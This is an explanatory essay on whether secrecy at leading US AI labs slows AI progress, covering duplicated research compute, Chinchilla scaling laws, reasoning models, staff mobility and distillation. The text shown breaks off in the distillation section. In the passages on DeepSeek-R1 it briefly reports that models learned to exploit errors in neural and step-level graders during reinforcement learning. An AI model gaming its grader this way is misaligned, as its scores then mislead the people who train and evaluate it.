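# Does secrecy among US AI labs slow AI progress?

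## What the labs keep secret, and the claim that it slows progress

The most capable AI models come from a handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to their models and publish little about how they train them. Most of the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, let anyone download their models and often publish long technical reports. Some researchers think the American labs' secrecy slows AI progress as a whole, because each lab spends money and time finding out things a competitor already knows. People in the field disagree sharply on the separate question of whether faster progress would be good.

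### How a lab makes a frontier model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the lab feeds the network enormous quantities of text, cut into fragments called tokens. The network predicts each next token, and a procedure called the optimiser adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, the lab trains the model to follow instructions, solve problems and carry out long tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores the attempt, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

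Every leading lab follows this outline, and anyone can read about it in a textbook. The secrets are in the details:

- The data mix: which sources, in what proportions, how heavily filtered, and how much text the lab generated with other models.
- The architecture, meaning the layout of the network. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the network works on any one token.
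- Optimiser settings, such as how large a step to take at each update and how to shrink the steps as training goes on. Bad values can ruin a run.
- Reinforcement learning methods: the tasks, the graders, and the tricks that keep a long run stable and stop the model from gaming its score.
- Engineering, above all the software that keeps a huge number of chips busy and recovers when some of them fail.
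- Negative results. An idea that failed leaves no trace in the finished product, so a rival can study a model for months without learning what its makers tried and dropped.

A training innovation is a change in data, architecture, optimiser, reinforcement learning or engineering that produces a better model with the same computing power. Researchers often express its value as effective compute, the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better techniques. If a new technique achieves the same result with half the compute, it doubles the effective compute of a training run of a given size.

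Labs mostly cannot look for such gains at full size, because a full-size run costs too much to repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual way round this. The company trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is training compute, c is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants estimated from the small runs. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. OpenAI published the graph but rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. Readers can therefore see that the method works but cannot tell how much compute GPT-4 took.

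Labs search for training innovations in much the same way, by trying ideas on small models and keeping those whose advantage seems to persist as the models grow. Experiment compute is the compute used for these trials and for failed runs, as opposed to the final training run. When a lab uses it to find out what another lab already knows, it duplicates research. The argument that secrecy slows progress depends largely on how much research is duplicated.

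### Closed models, open weights and open recipes

People in this debate use "open" to mean different things. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the OLMo family of open models, gave the standard distinctions in his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Some models, such as Claude and GPT, are available only through their makers' services. Others have open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. A smaller group also comes with training data and code, so that others can repeat or modify the work. Published material of that kind is called an open recipe.

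| | Closed model | Open weights | Open recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Claude, GPT | Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM | OLMo, SmolLM, Marin |
| Can outsiders run it on their own machines? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can they see the architecture? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can they see the training data and code? | No | In part at most | Yes |
| Can they see what failed? | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Releasing a model's weights reveals its architecture, because nobody can run the model without knowing it, but doesn't reveal the training data or the training steps. A lab can describe those in a technical report, though how much labs disclose varies a great deal. Lambert notes that NVIDIA releases a good amount of the training data for its Nemotron models, but not all of it. Meta went unusually far in 2022, when it published the training logbook of its OPT model along with the weights.

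Most open-weight releases leave out much of the information needed to reproduce the model's training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases and found that none included the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (May 2026) wrote that no truly open recipe existed for reinforcement learning at scale on mixture-of-experts models. This is a large gap because labs have been making many of their recent gains in that part of training.

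*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all had open-weight flagship models, yet they averaged 30, below the overall mean of about 41. A company can explain its training methods at length and still score badly, because many of the index's questions concern energy use, data labour, usage policies and effects on society. Still, the low average shows that releasing a model's weights does little to guarantee other disclosures.

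### From publication to secrecy

The American labs used to publish their research. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, in a paper called "Attention Is All You Need", and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that for about a decade technology companies had recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing, and their papers flowed back to the universities.

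The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the commercial stakes. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told its researchers to hold off sharing their work, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot (2023). A month later OpenAI released GPT-4. In the accompanying report, the company disclosed that the model was a transformer, that the training text was partly public and partly licensed, and that it had used reinforcement learning from human feedback. It withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, how the dataset was built and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI also said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

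By early 2024, withholding research was normal. Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, and the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic told him that it would publish all of its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities. Google DeepMind, which had kept more of the academic habit of publishing than most labs, tightened its rules later. In April 2025 the Financial Times described a stricter vetting process there, citing seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* carried part of the story, including a six-month embargo on papers the company considers strategic. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper under the new rules.

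Attempts to measure the change suggest that labs are disclosing less, though each has a weakness. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the questions and added companies in between, which accounts for part of the drop. Their comparisons of the same company across both years are stronger evidence. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the most transparent companies in the index, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Analytics Drift, which summarised Stanford's AI Index for 2026, developers released 80 of the previous year's 95 most notable models without training code, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all stopped giving the size of their datasets.

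A Stanford team led by John Ioannidis searched the scientific literature for papers by 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars, in a study covered in Chinese by 许 (2026) in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. The team counted the papers that had a company researcher as first or corresponding author, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, of whom eight had produced five or more such papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of what they disclose, so it makes them look more secretive than they are.

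AI labs have a commercial motive for secrecy. A drug company can publish a discovery and still own it, because a patent protects it. The researcher Nur Ahmed pointed out in the same article that AI companies get much less from disclosure. Google patented aspects of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta said nobody paid Google for it.

Safety is the other stated motive for secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic hold that the most powerful models are too dangerous to develop in the open, while Nvidia and Microsoft have publicly defended open models (The Business Times, *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI*, 2026). Because both competition and safety are reasons for secrecy, an outsider usually can't tell which one is motivating a lab.

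The labs' secrecy now extends to the work of outside evaluators. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, released a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted much of the most informative evidence, saying it could accelerate other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the redactions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The redactions indicate that Anthropic believes its rivals would move faster if they had this evidence.

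In late 2026, the best models are closed and most of the next tier is open. On 1 September, according to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmark scores, and open-weight models held the next four. Both American and Chinese companies release open-weight models. OpenAI and Google have released weights for lesser models, gpt-oss and Gemma. Meta, once the most open of the big American developers, now releases both open and closed models. In October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, a few days after unveiling a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some distance, but ranked it behind the best Chinese ones.

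### The claim and the main replies

The best-known version of the claim is in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (Ng, 2025), a July letter in The Batch, the newsletter of Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng. He wrote that American companies build their models secretively, so they spend huge sums to recruit people from one another who might know the "secret sauce" behind a competitor's success. Knowledge does circulate, he wrote, "but at high cost and slowly". He contrasted this with the rapid spread of knowledge among Chinese companies, which he thought could put China ahead of the United States.

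Labs do hire on this scale. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). But Google was paying for a rare talent as well as for whatever he knew, and nobody has worked out how much of the price was for each. Ng himself called secrecy a reasonable business strategy, and said that Chinese companies also poach each other's staff. He gives no estimate in his letter of how much secrecy slows the American labs.

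Lambert argued in May 2026 that Chinese labs save money by reading one another's reports, because they avoid "double-spending research compute", which may let them stay in the race for longer than outsiders expect. When DeepMind tightened its rules, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, warned that the change would hinder technological advances (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants a large public research commons, so that scientists can reach the frontier without joining one of a few secretive labs.

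Sceptics make three main replies. The first is that techniques leak anyway, so the diffusion lag (the time between one lab having a technique and its rivals using it) is too short to matter much. The second is that compute matters more than technique, and sharing techniques doesn't produce more chips. The third is that companies would invest less in research if they had to hand the results to their competitors.

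### Three questions under one claim

People who say that secrecy slows AI progress may mean any of three things:

- The best models in the world would improve faster if labs shared. This is frontier progress.
- Developers behind the leaders would catch up faster. Catch-up progress is the falling cost of matching a level that someone else has already reached.
- The same progress would cost less.

Secrecy can make labs duplicate work without slowing the frontier, as an invented example shows. Suppose two labs each use 100 units of experiment compute a year, and 40 of those units at each lab go to the same findings. Together they use 200 units and get 160 units' worth of distinct findings. Sharing would free 40 units. If the labs used those for new experiments, they would learn up to a quarter more each year, and the frontier might well move faster. But they could also cut their compute by a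 fifth and learn just as much as before. Now suppose one lab is ahead and already knows everything the other is working on. Sharing would then help the follower a great deal and the leader hardly at all.

People often use evidence for one of these effects as evidence for another. For example, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and that Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures measure catching up, and the gap would shrink if the followers sped up or the leaders slowed down, so its size is weak evidence of how fast the frontier would move under different rules.

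Ng writes about whether China can overtake the United States, so his argument is mainly about catching up. Lambert's argument is mainly about cost. Lambert expects the closed labs to gain less from other people's openness because they are already some months ahead. Sharing would speed up progress at the frontier only if the leading labs knew different things and each could use what the others knew.

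## How much research the labs repeat

Sharing can save compute only where labs now do the same work as one another. They do so in at least four ways:

- Independent discovery: two labs solve the same problem, neither knowing that the other has solved it.
- Rebuilding after a hint: a lab shows off a new ability without explaining it, and its rivals, who now know it is possible, work out how to get it.
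- Rerunning failures: a lab tries an idea that a competitor has already tried and dropped.
- Rebuilding infrastructure: each lab writes its own software for training on thousands of chips and runs into many of the same faults.

If labs published a full account of each new model, rivals could avoid much of the work of rebuilding its methods. Publication would do less to prevent labs from making the same discovery independently, because they often work on a problem at the same time and may finish before any of them publishes.

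### Where the compute goes

Lambert argues that Chinese labs save money by reading one another's reports. His argument rests on an estimate that about 80% of labs' compute, "with meaningful error bars", goes to research and development rather than to the final training run. A lab that can read which ideas worked for a competitor needs fewer trials before adopting them, so it could avoid some of that research compute.

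The 80% comes from two studies that used different methods. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the chip time used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It counted searches for good settings, comparisons of data mixes, failed runs and tests of individual components as development. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or 82.2%. The total excludes 4.9 million hours that Ai2 spent generating training data on a different type of chip.

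The development share was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%, because the final pretraining runs were so large. It was above 91% in every later stage. For Ai2's earlier models, which had a simpler pipeline, the overall share was only about 50%. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra stages, each of which required its own trials. About three quarters of Olmo 3's development hours still went to pretraining and data mixing, and less than a fifth to reinforcement learning. Even a very good reinforcement learning recipe from a competitor could therefore have saved Ai2 only a small part of the total.

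Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of final training runs with R&D compute spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Both companies had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated what each company's final runs cost using assumptions about chip efficiency and rental prices. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, and also compared the results with an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

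| Developer | Period or models | R&D compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates are quite uncertain. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research over "multiple years", which Epoch guessed to be two. Epoch assumed that GPT-4.5, a large model from that period, used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a cost of between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the top figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's $5 billion, so it seems safe to conclude that final runs are a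 minority of the total.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share on final runs drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu also warn that their figures measure spending. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the experiments' share of the actual computation is probably smaller than their share of the bill. (Morrison and colleagues read this caveat as widening the gap, but it narrows it.)

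So 80% is a reasonable figure for the share of spending outside the final runs, but a much less reliable estimate of what sharing could save. Epoch's R&D totals include generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released, and labs would have to do some of this whatever their rivals published. MiniMax and Zhipu work in the most open part of the industry, yet both spent over three quarters of their R&D compute on something other than final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this as evidence that labs still need to run experiments when they can borrow knowledge from others.

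Denain and Wu are more cautious. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, and MiniMax fits that prediction but Zhipu doesn't. They consider three data points too few to decide. The ratio may not settle the question anyway, because a lab that saves on one experiment can use what it saved to run another.

### The Chinchilla scaling laws

A lab with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. The compute needed for training is roughly

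C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. At fixed compute, doubling the model means halving the text. OpenAI published scaling laws in 2020 that favoured putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, and other developers followed them.

In March 2022 DeepMind showed that this was a mistake. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They found that a lab with more compute should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, it should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and four times the data.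 Chinchilla beat Gopher and three other models of between 175 and 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks.

Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these laws. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and often talks to staff at the big labs. He cites no documents and doesn't say how long before DeepMind the two companies knew. Their knowledge may also have come from a single discovery, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and some of them had worked on the 2020 scaling laws.

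If Shlegeris is right, DeepMind ran its 400 experiments to learn something at least two competitors already knew. Developers who didn't know the result probably lost more than those experiments cost, because they went on training models that were too large for their data, such as Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model. A better choice of size would have given them stronger models for the same money. Whether OpenAI could have prevented any of this by publishing depends on when it made the discovery.

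### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on these chains of thought, and that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, with "competitive advantage" among its stated reasons.

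By then the work was at least ten months old, since Shlegeris dates the project, then called Q*, to November 2023 or earlier. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the technique too.

In January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot each published their own version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report, describes in some detail what the researchers had to work out, including how to score the model's attempts. They used simple rules that checked whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct, whether code passed its tests, and whether the model had laid out its reasoning in the required format. They avoided using another neural network to judge reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors.

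They also needed to train the model on the scores without using much compute. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, which its researchers had published in 2024. Here the model writes a group of sixteen answers to the same question, and each answer i gets an "advantage"

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its score and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for a separate network to estimate how well the model should have done.

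With this method, DeepSeek found it could skip the usual first step of having the model imitate worked examples. Its experimental model R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning alone. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this by training first on a few thousand readable examples, then with reinforcement learning, then with more supervised training on selected outputs, and finally with another round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement contained none of these details.

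The training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $294,000. That figure excludes the base model and the earlier experiments, including trials on a 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek doesn't give the cost of those trials. In Ai2's reinforcement learning, development used about eleven times as much compute as the final runs. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, its trials would have cost a little over $3 million. This extrapolation is crude, but even several times that amount would be tiny compared with the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

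Moonshot and DeepSeek repeated each other's work even though both companies are open. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot's researchers wrote that earlier published work on reinforcement learning had not produced competitive results, and described the training techniques, data recipes and infrastructure they had developed themselves. Moonshot could have read DeepSeek's 2024 paper, but the two companies released their finished reports in the same month, too late for either to use the other's.

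Neither case is a clean example of rediscovery. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* cites press reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek had more to work from than a public announcement. Publication of R1 also seems to have helped other researchers. One quoted in the same article thought that almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

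Strong researchers can sometimes come close to reproducing another lab's work from little more than a hint. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the reasoning technique behind OpenAI's o1 within about two weeks of the model's announcement. In a better-documented example from biology, a small academic team knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

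All this suggests that rebuilding o1 after its announcement took little compute, at least for DeepSeek. The followers lost more in the ten months or more before the announcement, because they didn't know the approach deserved a serious attempt.

### Failed experiments and infrastructure

Repeated failures are harder to find, because most labs never mention what failed. DeepSeek did. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the R1 project from the company's report and describes two ideas that DeepSeek dropped early. One was to reward the model for each correct step of its reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right, and the model again learned to exploit the grader. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and had worked well in game-playing programs. It needs a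 second model to guide the search, and DeepSeek struggled to train a good one.

A lab that reads this can skip both ideas or look for a way around the specific obstacles. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI tried them before o1. If it did, it could have saved DeepSeek the work by publishing the results. Shlegeris suggests another possible case. He thinks OpenAI's staff learned long before other people that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. That information would have been valuable to anyone planning a large run on the opposite assumption.

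Ai2 similarly complains that closed labs use much of their compute on experiments and intermediate results that never leave the company. Ai2 develops open models, so it has an interest in saying this, but nobody disputes the basic fact. It is harder to estimate how much of this work the labs repeat. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites Chalmers and Glasziou's estimate that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted, partly because researchers don't take account of earlier evidence, including unpublished failures. But that estimate, from 2009, is for medical research and includes several other kinds of waste, so it doesn't measure the overlap between AI labs.

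Published failures are also an imperfect guide. An idea may fail because the base model was too weak or the code had a bug, and then work a year later. Labs with new models have good reason to retry some of what DeepSeek dropped.

Ai2 ran into an infrastructure bottleneck when it trained its reasoning models. One set of chips generated answers, and another used them to update the model. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the second set sat idle about 75% of the time waiting for them. Ai2's engineers changed the system so that the two sets no longer had to run in sync. They also packed answers of different lengths together, which avoided an estimated 54% waste. Any lab doing this kind of training is likely to meet the same bottleneck.

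Lambert sees this repetition even among companies that support open models. They take shared tools, improve them privately and keep the better version to themselves, so the public tools fall behind. He thinks companies will probably have to do this less for an open ecosystem to get the full savings. Much of the duplicated effort is engineers' time, which the 80% figure doesn't cover.

### How much compute could sharing free?

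Nobody has published the overlap between labs' experiments, so any estimate has to assume one. Suppose there are four labs of equal size, each spending 80% of its R&D compute on experiments. Suppose also that a fraction q of those experiments concern questions that all four are investigating, and that with perfect sharing only one lab would need to answer each question. The share of all R&D compute that sharing would free is then

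F = e × q × (n − 1)/n

where e is the experiment share (0.8) and n is the number of labs (4). The last term is there because one lab still has to do the work, so three quarters of the overlapping compute is surplus.

The table gives each lab 100 units of R&D compute, for a total of 400, of which 320 go to experiments.

| | A quarter of experiments overlap | Half of experiments overlap |
|---|---|---|
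| Compute now spent on overlapping questions | 80 units | 160 units |
| Compute needed if one lab answered each | 20 units | 40 units |
| Compute freed | 60 units | 120 units |
| Freed compute as a share of all R&D compute | 15% | 30% |
| Extra distinct experiments if the labs reinvested it | 23% | 60% |

In the last row, the four labs run 320 units of experiments in total. Of these, 260 are now distinct if a quarter overlap, and 200 if half do. With sharing, all 320 would be distinct.

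A 15% saving on OpenAI's estimated R&D compute in 2024 would be $750 million, and a 30% saving would be $1.5 billion. Both are more than the roughly $500 million it spent on final training runs. Budgets have since grown much larger. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists nearly $10 billion of compute and infrastructure spending by Anthropic in the third quarter. Both totals cover more than R&D, so the percentages don't apply to them directly.

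For a given amount of overlap, the calculation gives an upper bound on the compute that sharing would free. It assumes that labs share everything at once, that no lab needs to check or adapt another's results, and that hiring and leaks don't already prevent some repetition. It also assumes that all four labs work on every overlapping question. If only two labs worked on each one, the savings would fall to 10% and 20%.

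It is not an upper bound on how much sharing might help, because a lab would also get results from experiments it would never have run, and perhaps combine them with its own.

### Repetition the labs would still need

Some repeated work is verification. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their scaling laws in three ways. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the third, using data they reconstructed from the paper's graphs. They found that the published curve fitted the data badly and disagreed with the other two methods, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The central advice survived, and a later re-examination, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*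 (2025), supported it. But if four labs relied on a single unchecked result, they would all repeat its mistakes, and in a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, a mistake can cost far more than the check.

Labs also have to fit a technique to their own systems. Lambert, who wants more sharing, calls building the best model an art of integrating hardware, data and infrastructure, all of which keep changing. A setting that works on one architecture may make training unstable on another. About 35% of Olmo 3's development compute went to mid-training and data mixing, where the best choices depend on the lab's data. A competitor with different data could borrow the general approach but would have to repeat many comparisons.

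If half of the work that seems surplus were necessary for reasons like these, the savings in the four-lab example would fall to 7.5% and 15% of R&D compute. Both the one-half figure and the amount of overlap are guesses.

Nobody has directly measured how much research AI labs duplicate. That would require seeing several companies' experiment records and judging which experiments answered the same question, which would be hard even with full access. OpenAI alone ranks about 300 internal research projects, according to the notes to the Core Memory Podcast's interview with its research chief Mark Chen, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Two labs' projects could share a name but test different things, or look unrelated but reach the same result. The cases outsiders know about, such as Chinchilla and o1, are a poor sample because people remember them for the importance of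 the discovery. Most of the compute goes to ordinary experiments that outsiders never hear about.

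## How techniques spread between labs that do not publish

Closed labs learn a good deal about one another's unpublished methods. Researchers change jobs and talk to friends at other companies, and they can see from each new model what is possible. Keeping a technique secret wastes little research if it reaches every leading lab within weeks, but a delay of a year or more leaves time for several labs to repeat the full work of discovering it. How much detail gets through also matters, because hearing a rumour that a method works saves a competitor much less effort than learning the settings that make it work.

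### Staff who change employer

A researcher who moves to a competitor takes whatever they remember, including which ideas failed. Few other legal channels reveal failed experiments. Trade secret law forbids taking code, data or documents, so the new employer still has to rebuild those. One person also knows only some of a lab's methods. Someone who tuned the reinforcement learning may not know how the data team filters web pages.

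California makes these moves easy. Its law has voided almost all non-compete agreements since 1872, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic probably learned more about both labs through hiring than they learned about it.

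Economists have studied non-competes by comparing American states with different rules on them. Michigan dropped its ban in 1985, apparently by accident, and Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* that inventors there then changed jobs less often. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied changes in state rules between 1991 and 2014 in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, and found that patenting fell by 16% to 19% over the ten years after a typical increase in enforceability. So across American industry, free movement of staff seems to have helped innovation more than it discouraged companies from paying for research. AI labs patent little of what they discover, so the effect may be a different size for them.

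Pay affects where researchers take their knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some people leave the richest labs for smaller ones, such as France's Mistral, but others go the opposite way, and most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay. Hiring therefore probably spreads techniques most among the leading American labs, which are also the labs whose secrecy matters most for frontier progress.

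### Talk among researchers

Buck Shlegeris often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and says some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like leaks of important proprietary information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that anyone who wanted the labs' secrets could go to a party in San Francisco or look through the office windows.

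Aschenbrenner thinks a short conversation would be enough to pass on many key secrets. That is plausible for some, such as the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training text, which fits in one sentence. A data-filtering pipeline or the software that keeps thousands of chips busy can't be explained so briefly. A lab can learn from a conversation which direction to try, and sometimes a crucial number, but its engineers still have to build the system.

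Gossip also fails to spread some important secrets, apparently including OpenAI's early work on reasoning models. As far as Shlegeris knows, relatively little information was ever common knowledge across the frontier companies without also being public. There would probably be much more if gossip quickly spread most techniques between labs. The shortage suggests that a secret usually either stays inside one company or soon becomes public.

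### What a release gives away

A new product shows that something can be done, even if its maker explains nothing. The best-studied case is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' 2022 study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traced how nine models of this type were developed. It covers a period when the leading labs still published most of their methods, so it is a better guide to that period than to the present.

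DeepMind and Google's own AI labs already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but had not realized how useful it would be or how predictably models would improve as they got bigger. Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3, took 23 months to match it with OPT-175B. Across the nine cases, the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the other labs more than anything else did.

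Rethink Priorities also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have discovered one or the other after about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. This is a judgement about events that never happened, and the interval is very wide, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate how long complete secrecy about a major advance would have delayed other labs.

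OpenAI published its method for GPT-3, so the GPT-3 case is weak evidence of how long a lab needs to work out a method for itself. AlphaFold 2 and its academic rival RoseTTAFold provide better evidence. DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2's results at a protein-structure competition in late 2020 but did not publish a full account until 15 July 2021, the day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

According to Epoch AI, the academics knew the outline of DeepMind's design:

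- The program took in an alignment of related protein sequences, which shows which parts of a protein have changed together during evolution.
- It processed them with attention, the mechanism at the heart of the transformer.
- DeepMind had trained the whole system end to end, from the sequences to the predicted shape.
- The part that produced the final shape respected the geometry of space, so turning the input turned the prediction with it.

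The team that built RoseTTAFold did not know the specific architecture of DeepMind's program, the quantities DeepMind trained it to minimise, or the other training innovations. These missing details probably explain some of the gap in accuracy that remained after seven months, but RoseTTAFold's smaller training run (four weeks on 64 chips) may also explain some of it.

Epoch AI compares cases like this to the four-minute mile, because once one team succeeds, others put real effort into doing the same. Reasoning models also spread this way after o1.

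Competitors can also study how a released model behaves. Its speed gives a rough idea of its size, and Epoch AI guesses on this basis that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the full versions. Unusual words and phrases that a model uses often can hint at which other model produced some of its training data. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give it. These methods don't reveal the data mix or the reinforcement learning tasks. Shlegeris expects outsiders to learn even less as companies move from selling plain models to finished products, such as research assistants, where users can't be sure what the model is doing.

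### How distillation copies an ability

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original version, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training minimises

L = −Σ_v p_T(v | x) log p_S(v | x)

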